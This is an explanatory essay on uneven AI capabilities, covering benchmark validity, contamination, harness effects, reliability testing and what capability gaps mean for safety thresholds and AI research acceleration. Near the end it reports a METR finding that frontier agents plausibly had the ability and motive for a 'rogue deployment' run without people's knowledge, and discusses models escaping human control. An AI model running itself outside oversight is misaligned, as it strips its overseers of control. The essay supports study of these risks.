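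A model may lack the tool it needs to time a run. A runner might ask a voice assistant to time a mile, then report a few seconds later that the run is over. If the software around the model provides no clock, the model cannot measure how much time has passed, and any time it gives is made up. Better reasoning would not supply the missing measurement, although the model could learn to respond that it has no stopwatch.

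An error can have more than one cause. On 44% of Wu and colleagues' questions, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 identified the plan as impossible but helped with it anyway. A learned shortcut may explain why a model misses a problem, but not why it continues after identifying one. In these cases, the model more likely interpreted the question as a request for a calculation even if the plan was impossible.

The cause of an error also affects how much fixing it is likely to help with other tasks. A model that learned how its tokens are spelled should get better at rhymes and anagrams as well as at counting letters. Better perception of angles could help a model read pressure gauges and other dials. Giving it a stopwatch helps only with timing, and training it on the answer to one famous question may not help with anything else.

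### Telling a patched example from a repaired skill

Once an error becomes famous, a developer can add the question and the correct answer to the training data. Online discussion of the error may also end up there unintentionally. Either way, the model may learn to answer that question without getting better at similar ones.

A model that searches the web can look up the answer. In the original test, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving in four of ten runs. When Opper later asked a version of the question, Sonar Pro chose driving and cited descriptions of the car wash test. Most models did not benefit in this way from the question being well known. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

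Li and colleagues expose a patch by changing one fact so that the correct answer reverses. For example, someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card should walk. A model that has learned to answer "drive" whenever a question mentions a car wash will get the original question right and this one wrong.

The researchers wrote 100 such pairs, which differ by only a few words. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each. They then measured how much a model's choices change:

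S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the cautious option, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applies, and p_R is how often it still chooses that option when the requirement no longer applies. A perfect model has an S of 1, and a model that always answers "drive" has an S of 0.

| Model | Requirement applies (p_A) | Requirement removed (p_R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
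| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect if the test includes only questions where the requirement applies, but it chose the cautious option in 18% of cases where there was no longer a reason to. All ten models in the study made this mistake more often than they missed a real requirement. A general tendency towards caution could explain this mistake as well as a patch could, so a low S shows that a model is not following the requirement but doesn't show why.

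The human raters nearly always noticed the requirement, which also weakens the objection that people fail these questions too. Their scores are somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions.

Paired questions can also show that an apparent fix has not corrected the error. Li and colleagues told models to list the necessary conditions before answering. On their earlier set of 500 questions, this raised the share that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the 100 pairs, the same instruction barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy where a requirement applied, but made the model more likely to apply a requirement where there was none.

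Even the grading can hide the difference. GPT-5.4 graded a sample of answers both with and without a note about the hidden requirement. With the note, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the requirement no longer applied. Without the note, it graded every answer correctly.

The same approach works for other famous errors. If the question is which version of a program is newer, 9.11 or 9.9, the correct answer is 9.11, so a model that has only memorised "9.9" will fail. In the kiwi problem, the five small kiwis can be changed to five rotten ones that Oliver throws away. The correct answer is then 185, but a model that has learned to ignore any remark about five kiwis will still answer 190.

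## Testing whether a capability is general or narrow

Changing one fact in a famous puzzle can reveal that a model has memorised the answer. Finding out whether a whole capability is general takes a longer series of tests, because a high score can come from memory or luck, and a low one from a faulty test or a poor interface. The first two of the seven steps below check whether a score is trustworthy, and the other five look for the limits of the capability.

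### Start with a precise claim

The claim that a model "is good at mathematics" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which problems count, what help the model gets or how often it has to succeed. A testable claim would be that the model solves at least 85% of new school-level word problems on its first attempt, without tools, however the problems are worded. Task-demand scales like those of Zhou and colleagues can define "school-level" more precisely.

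A high score on familiar problems is weak evidence that a capability is general. Chollet (2019), who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new task differs from that experience. With enough training data, a developer can get a high score on almost any single task, but the score is then a poor guide to how the system will perform on tasks that nobody prepared it for.

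*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of it. The steps below assume only that how a system acquired a skill affects how far the skill extends, so they don't depend on settling what "intelligence" means.

The test problems must also represent the capability being claimed. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty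 estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

One of Bean and colleagues' examples is the AIME, which bans calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Another example is GSM8K, which they consider generally valid as a test of school mathematics but weaker as evidence for claims about logical reasoning.

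Kearns explains that benchmarks of one ability should agree with each other and be distinguishable from benchmarks of other abilities. It is easy to find benchmarks that agree, but in Epoch AI's comparison, model rankings from tests in different fields were almost as similar as rankings from tests in the same field.

### Step 1: rule out the interface

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

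GPT-6 Astra's score also depends heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long record with a summary.

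| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each column. At the same reasoning effort, the two columns differ by between 36 and 81 points.

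OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

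OpenAI does not give a separate score for each setting. Preserved reasoning may not be the main cause, because Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort at "none", when there should be little reasoning to preserve. However, the standard results are too irregular for a firm conclusion, since Astra did better there with no reasoning than with low effort.

Both figures describe Astra under different conditions, and which one is relevant depends on the claim. The standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

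The adapter's result is better evidence for the claim that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game at all. The adapter contains no hints about the games and mainly lets the model keep track of its own earlier work, as any human player does. A player who forgets the plan after every move may lose without being bad at planning. ARC Prize reasonably replies that the standard harness supplies everything needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. On this view, good note-taking is part of the ability being tested.

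Some harnesses give a model new abilities. One called PRO-LONG let Astra write and run code, which it used to build a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no code interpreter.

The adapter result fits Chollet's definition fairly well. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. But counting actions measures only the experience a player gains within a game, and Chollet's definition also counts whatever Astra learned from other games and puzzles in training.

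### Step 2: rule out contamination and broken tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of software engineering. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The model receives the issue and the code and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have meant that coding skill was levelling off.

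OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
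- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages come to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the problems except these would score 83.6%. The leading score was within three points of that, so the slow progress was poor evidence that coding skill had stalled. The true ceiling is uncertain, because some flawed problems may be solvable and OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably.

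Contamination has the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some original fixes, and Gemini did so from a problem's ID alone.

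Contamination can raise scores more when a benchmark's tests are broken. For example, a test may require an arbitrary function name that the task description doesn't give. A model can't deduce that name, but it can remember it if it saw the name in training. Above a certain score, further gains on such a benchmark may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of these had tests so incomplete that partial fixes could pass, so errors could now raise scores as well as lower them. The independent organisation Epoch AI also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page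 *SWE-bench Verified*.

Researchers can guard against both problems by writing new tasks, keeping them private and having people check a sample of the model's passes as well as its failures. A score on a contaminated test can't show whether the model has the skill, because the model may have remembered the answers whether or not it could have worked them out.

### Step 3: reword problems without changing them

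If a model relies on recognising familiar phrasing, its performance should fall when researchers reword a problem. *GSM-Symbolic* used a related method, changing the names and numbers in school problems. Bean and colleagues recommend building such variations into benchmarks, because human exams seldom include several versions of the same question.

In an example with invented numbers, researchers test the claim about word problems on 200 problems, each in an original and a reworded version. People confirm that both versions have the same answer, require the same steps and are equally clear. The model solves 90% of the originals and 78% of the rewordings.

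| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The drop depends only on the 36 pairs in which the model got one version right and the other wrong. Let b be the number it failed only when reworded, c the number it failed only in the original, and n the number of pairs:

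drop = (b − c) / n = (30 − 6) / 200 = 0.12

The standard error, which measures how much this figure would vary between samples, is

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(36 − 2.88) / 200 ≈ 0.029

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so the interval for the 12-point drop is about 6.4 to 17.6 points. Treating the original and reworded problems as unrelated sets would give a wider interval, from 4.9 to 19.1, because it would ignore that hard originals tend to have hard rewordings.

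Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If wording made no difference, each of the 36 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would occur about once in 14,000 experiments. But some of the 30 failures are probably due to chance, as the six failures in the other direction suggest. Running the originals twice would show how often the model's result changes without rewording.

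The model does not meet the claim that it solves at least 85% of problems whatever their wording, because the 95% interval for its success rate on reworded problems is 72.3% to 83.7%. A claim of at least 70% would have passed the same test. The model also solved the reworded versions of 150 of the 180 problems it had solved in their original wording, so calling its performance mere memorisation would be an overstatement.

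A smaller test, with 50 pairs in the same proportions, would have given an interval of about 0.7 to 23.3 points, which is too wide to distinguish a trivial effect from a serious one.

### Step 4: move away from familiar problems

Rewording a problem doesn't change its solution, so a model may still recognise it. New problems remove this possibility, and testing on several sets of them, each less similar to the familiar problems than the last, shows how far the capability extends.

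Chollet distinguishes three levels of generalisation. Local generalisation covers new examples of a known task. Broad generalisation covers a family of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Success at one level doesn't justify claiming that a system can generalise at a higher level.

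Researchers should define distance by a change they make themselves, such as a longer input or a different rule. Pang and Wang did this with their string puzzles, with 1,024 problems in each test set. Their scoring rule also prevents a model from earning full marks by listing many guesses. If a problem requires k answers and the model submits m, of which c are correct and different from each other, its score is

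score = min(c, k) / max(k, m)

A model that needs 20 guesses to find two correct answers therefore scores 2/20, or 10%.

Distant problems are often harder as well as less familiar, so some decline is normal. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it will solve 90% of five-step problems but only 67% of 20-step problems, even though its method never changes. A fall much larger than the extra steps can explain is a stronger sign of narrowness. Pang and Wang's model, for example, fell from about 90% to 6% when it stopped using its better method. Testing people on the same problems helps separate difficulty from unfamiliarity.

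Programs can generate many new problems, but the problems have to be fair. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes an ARC puzzle on a three-by-three grid in which the position of the grey cell in each row determines that row's colour. One existing program extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. This is consistent with the original examples, but someone who had seen only those examples would have little reason to expect it. Failure on the wider grid would therefore be weak evidence that the solver had missed the original rule.

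### Step 5: check whether the model can use what it can explain

Asking for an explanation is a quick way to assess a person's competence. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that questions about an underlying principle, a hypothetical change or a difficult case can show that someone's competence is robust, even without a long record of past performance.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short test can show whether a person understands a concept because people tend to misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake. The paper calls a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept a "keystone".

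In their formal definition, an interpretation f labels each statement or example as a valid or invalid use of the concept, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set S is a keystone if every human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on all of S but disagrees with it somewhere else. The name refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

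The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognise examples, produce examples that met given constraints, and edit examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and it recognised this when asked.

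| Use of the concept | Potemkin rate |
|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 |
| Producing examples | 0.40 |
| Editing examples | 0.40 |

The potemkin rate is based on the share of wrong answers about concepts that the model had defined correctly. For recognition, where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled this share so that guessing would give a rate of 1. The recognition rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of answers were wrong. A critical post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three rates, to 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. The published table mentions doubling only for recognition, so halving the other two seems unjustified.

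The post's more serious objection is that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people fail. The post's author guesses that people would have lower error rates than 20–30%, and still regards the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. The missing baseline weakens the argument as well as the data, because a definition counts as a keystone only if people who can give it can also use the concept. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one.

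In a separate automated test, a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and then graded its own answers. The test gave a rate of 0.62, which is also doubled, so the grades were wrong about 31% of the time. The researchers call this rate a lower bound because a model may fail to notice its own mistakes. But the method counts every disagreement as a misunderstanding, including careless slips and disagreements over ambiguous questions, so it could also overstate the problem.

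Beger and colleagues applied the idea from that study to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, a model had to use the rule in five ways: write it as a program, recognise valid examples, create an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. The models produced the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of puzzles but passed all five tests for only 21% to 58%. The drop for each model was between 25 and 52 percentage points.

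Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues calculate a baseline of this kind from each model's results to show how much of the drop to expect. They also found that models often contradicted their own rule after stating it correctly as a program, which is better evidence than the drop of a gap between explaining a rule and using it. Most models ran with low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might narrow the gap.

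The models passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of the 50 new puzzles. Some models had probably seen the public puzzles in training, but the new ones also seem harder, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in scores comes from unfamiliarity. The human check was modest, since the researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it.

### Step 6: inspect the method as well as the answer

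A model may reach the right answer by a method that will fail on other problems, or find a sound rule but make a mistake in applying it. A test that scores only answers gives full marks in the first case and none in the second, even though the second is better evidence of a general capability.

Researchers can start by reading the model's written reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses labels such as "lucky guess" for a correct answer with invalid or irrelevant reasoning, "shortcut" for missing steps, and "post-hoc rationalization" for reasoning that seems to have come after the answer. Reading the reasoning also revealed GPT-5.2's memory of the `edit_only` parameter.

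The labels involve judgement. Pang and Wang used another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to sort solutions into derivation and enumeration, and checked its reliability. They counted everything except pure guessing as derivation, so a high share of derivation doesn't mean every solution was elegant.

A model's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its answer, so it is safer to choose problems on which different methods give different results. Suppose a model is asked for a program that sorts lists, but the program it writes only contains the correct outputs for the three lists in the test. The program will pass that test and fail on a fourth list, whatever explanation the model gives.

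Beger and colleagues use this principle when they ask the model to write a rule as a program. They run the program on the original examples, about 250 further examples and 50 newly generated ones, which catches rules that fit only a few cases. A correct program shows that the model can produce the rule, though it may have used another method to generate its output grid.

### Step 7: repeat the runs and report reliability

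Two runs of the same model can get almost the same score but succeed on different problems. In Beger and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, about 47% on average, but only 146 puzzles (36.5%) in both.

An average score can't show whether a model fails on the same problems every time or fails at random. Suppose one model always solves the same 80% of problems, while another has an independent 80% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both average 80%. But if each model attempts every problem five times, the first solves 80% of the problems on all five attempts, while the second does so for only about 33% (0.8⁵). Users could learn to avoid the problems the first model can't solve, but the second could fail on any problem.

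A perfect record on a few runs is also limited evidence of reliability. A model that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so the models that passed the car wash test in all ten runs could be less reliable than their record suggests. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 successes in a row.

Researchers should also choose the settings in advance and report every run. Picking the best of several results raises the score even if the model hasn't improved. If six runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best will be about 2.5 points above the average. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which was changed to 99.9% at launch. Those figures match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort,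 so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best of the six settings. The difference hardly matters at this level, but the same choice could change the order of two closely matched models.

### From results to conclusions

The conclusions in this table apply only to the tasks and conditions in the original claim.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The success rate stays at or above the claimed level on rewordings, new problems and related uses, with a sound method and repeated runs | General within the stated range |
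| The model does well on familiar problems but much worse on rewordings or new problems that people find equally easy | Narrow |
| The score is low with one harness and high with another that adds no help specific to the task | Hidden by the interface |
| The interval includes both a trivial and a serious drop | Undecided: test more problems |
| The model may have seen the answers, or the tests reject correct ones | Undecided: use new problems or repair the tests |
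| Performance falls on new problems that are also harder for people | Undecided: match the difficulty |

A claim that a capability is general needs a stated range of tasks, because no system can do well on every conceivable task. This is because any set of examples fits more than one rule. The sequence 2, 4, 6 could continue with 8 if each number increases by two, or with 10 if each is the sum of the previous two. A learner that expects 8 will do well where the first rule is common and badly where the second is. Chollet defines the range relative to humans, and he designed the original ARC puzzles to require only knowledge close to what humans are born with.

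The same model can therefore be general over one range and narrow over another, as Pang and Wang's model was. Astra's 99.9% score is evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar games with fixed rules and definite goals when it can keep track of its earlier work. ARC Prize notes that such games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

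## What unevenness means for forecasts and safety thresholds

An AI system's skills often do not depend on one another in the ways people assume, so one striking failure or success can mislead people about how dangerous AI is or how fast it will advance. Relying on such assumptions, people often infer that a system that fails at something easy cannot do anything dangerous, that a system that excels at one thing will soon excel at everything, or that a system's weak spots will hold back everything else it does.

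### Easy failures and dangerous abilities

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra failed its first attempt to drive a car around cones in an empty car park. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Under the framework's 2025 version, a model reaches this level if it can use tools, without human help, to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

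A model's silly mistake is evidence that it can't do a dangerous task only if the task needs the same skill, and even then a criminal using the model may supply what it lacks. An expert hacker can be a bad driver, and few people would doubt the hacker's expertise because of it. It is more tempting to doubt a model's expertise when it lacks common sense, such as when it tells someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash, because people, unlike models, normally acquire common sense before expertise.

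Unreliability also offers less protection than it seems to. An agent that succeeded 5% of the time would be useless for booking flights, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Repeated attempts work only if failures have few consequences for the attacker, and in practice they may alert the target.

A model that does badly on most tests is unlikely to be an expert hacker, because scores on different tests correlate across models. A single weak spot in a strong model is much weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous skill, and a direct test of that skill is better evidence than either.

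Developers set separate thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons because an average score can hide a large increase in one dangerous capability. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, for example, the Artificial Analysis index hardly moved, while the score for exploiting recent software flaws rose about sevenfold. Separate thresholds also let a developer restrict help with hacking without restricting help with chemistry.

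Looking only at separate peaks also has a weakness. Morris and colleagues point out that a catastrophic act such as a biological attack usually requires a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. They recommend also tracking a model's "floor", the general level of ability above which its peaks rise. They think a rising floor makes new dangerous peaks more likely, because specialised abilities are easier to build on broad general ability. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

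### Whether one strength predicts the rest

The general factor in benchmark scores and METR's comparison of nine benchmarks both give some support to the idea that a system which excels at one thing will soon excel at others. METR's *Featured Research* summarises the comparison as showing "generally similar rates of improvement". But if two skills improve at the same rate, the weaker one stays the same number of months behind.

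Computer use was about two years behind software in that comparison, or six doublings at one every four months. If another skill were also six doublings behind but doubled only every 20 months, as Tesla's driver-assistance system did, it would need ten years to reach the same level. The wait depends on how fast the weaker field improves, which we can't learn from the stronger field's scores.

*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay from Second Thoughts, notes that someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores of 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. By 2018, models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark and were still useless for most tasks. The essay concludes that performance on one benchmark does little to predict performance on another. That is too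 strong as a claim about which models are best, since models usually rank similarly on different tests, but it is more convincing about when a skill will start to improve.

### How much a weak spot slows the whole

A weak spot can limit an entire job, and a formula known as Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

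overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of a ten-hour job ten times faster, those eight hours shrink to 48 minutes. The other two hours don't change, so the whole job takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster.

| Speed of the 80% | Speed of the 20% | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | Unchanged | 3.6 times faster |
| 100 times faster | Unchanged | 4.8 times faster |
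| Instant | Unchanged | 5 times faster |
| 10 times faster | Twice as fast | 5.6 times faster |

The weak spot limits the overall speedup to five times, however good the AI becomes at everything else. Still, making the job run 3.6 times faster is a large change. The slow part now takes up 71% of the remaining time, so doubling its speed would save more time than making the rest instant. Developers therefore have a strong reason to work on whatever is holding a system back.

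The formula assumes that the job keeps the same parts. In practice, people may drop a slow step or find a way around it. AI can also add work. In the example, if someone needs an extra hour to check the output, the job takes 3.8 hours and the speed-up falls to 2.6.

Morris and colleagues apply similar reasoning to employment. They suggest that uneven systems are more likely to complement workers, who keep an advantage wherever the AI is weak. A system with more even abilities might have little effect on employment until it became cheaper than a person, and then replace whole jobs quickly. If so, slow change in employment so far would be poor evidence that later change will also be slow.

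### AI research as a test case

AI research is a useful test of this reasoning because companies have begun to measure how much of that research their own systems do. AI's abilities are uneven here too. Globaia, which charts data on AI, describes a list of 62 research tasks that Epoch AI rated in June 2026. AI already leads in writing code and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on and how to divide computing power.

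Across 378 kinds of task that Anthropic assessed, the share that Claude "led" rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Globaia. Claude led a task if it took a high-level request and did most of the work, and a person approved the result. It did not fully automate any part of the work. Anthropic designed the measure and used Claude to produce the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. When Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with staff ratings, they matched exactly 59% of the time, whereas two staff members rating the same task matched only 35% of the time.

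According to OpenAI figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully. The success rate for such tasks therefore overstates what the agents can do alone.

The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to the conclusions quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, mainly because it helps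 researchers, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The bottleneck formula shows how help of this kind could matter even though Claude leads only a quarter of the work. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's findings to estimate a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. If 26% of the work ran ten times faster and the rest stayed the same, the whole would run only 1.3 times faster. It would run about 1.7 times faster if the other 74% ran about 1.3 times faster. This calculation is only an illustration, because Anthropic's percentages do not measure time and faster work need not bring equally faster progress.

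Bottlenecks may also help explain why individual gains look so much larger than the company's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they are right, the company's work overall would go only twice as fast if the gain applied to 55% of it and nothing else changed. The estimates may well be wrong, since METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

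Output figures have a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase in code implies that AI makes individual researchers more than twice as productive.

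METR's estimate has serious limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. According to Infobae, the benchmark index behind the estimate covers easily verified tasks. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, and adding other companies' models lowers the measured acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4, according to Globaia. The findings are good evidence that weak spots have not prevented acceleration on well-specified tasks, but they leave its size uncertain and provide little evidence about messier work.

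They also do not show whether each gain will speed up the next. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and is not confident. If the pace stays doubled, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain does speed up the next, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth.

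Safety thresholds need to allow for this kind of partial automation, because a developer that waited for AI to master every research task would get its warning too late. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument about research risks overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

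### Two views of what gaps mean for safety

Morris and colleagues give two opposing accounts of how unevenness affects risk. In one, which they call the "Golem Problem" after the clay servant of Jewish folklore, a model has superhuman skill in coding or science but lacks the common sense to use it safely. Such a model might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, or help someone with bad intentions.

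In the other account, the gaps make a system safer. A specialized system that cannot carry out a complex plan across several fields depends on people to fill in the missing parts. It may therefore be less likely to escape human control than a system with an even profile, and people would have more chances to notice a problem. Morris and colleagues say that researchers have not yet established how unevenness relates to real risks.

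Both accounts can be true of the same model because they concern different dangers. A gap in a model's abilities offers little protection against misuse if the person misusing the model can fill it. It offers more protection against a model acting alone, but only if the missing skill is necessary and the model cannot get it from a tool or another model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that their agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. Any gaps in those models' abilities were evidently not enough to rule this out.

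Dependence on people also helps only if they catch the errors. The Boston Consulting Group consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on the task outside its range. Morris and colleagues warn of the same danger, that users who see a system do some tasks very well will overestimate it on its weakest tasks and trust it too much.

### The 2025 list of limitations

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, has listed what separates current systems from ones that could automate most mental work. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, identified eight limitations from interviews, a workshop and published research, using evidence up to September 2025. The table compares the six areas in AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* with later evidence.

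| Area | AISI's assessment in 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | Behind mathematics and coding | Mixed reports on GPT-6.2 Astra's writing, and little direct measurement |
| Long tasks | People ahead on tasks of more than a few hours | A horizon of about 17 hours on software tasks by April 2026 |
| Messy environments | A vending machine run by Claude made no profit | A best score of 53.9% on simulated business workflows |
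| Reliability | Occasional errors, often made confidently | Ten models averaged 46% on a simple question about fitting tyres in July 2026 |
| Learning on the job | No clear mechanism for improving after deployment | GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games while playing them |
| Original insight | Research agents mostly recycled existing ideas | GPT-6 Astra helped improve a long-standing result on prime numbers |

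The clearest change is in forecasts for long tasks. AISI extrapolated from a doubling time of seven months to predict that models would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. Globaia gives a newer doubling time of 129 days. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.3 doublings from 17 hours, so the newer rate would bring the date forward to mid-2027. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this calculation mainly shows how sensitive such forecasts are to the assumed rate.

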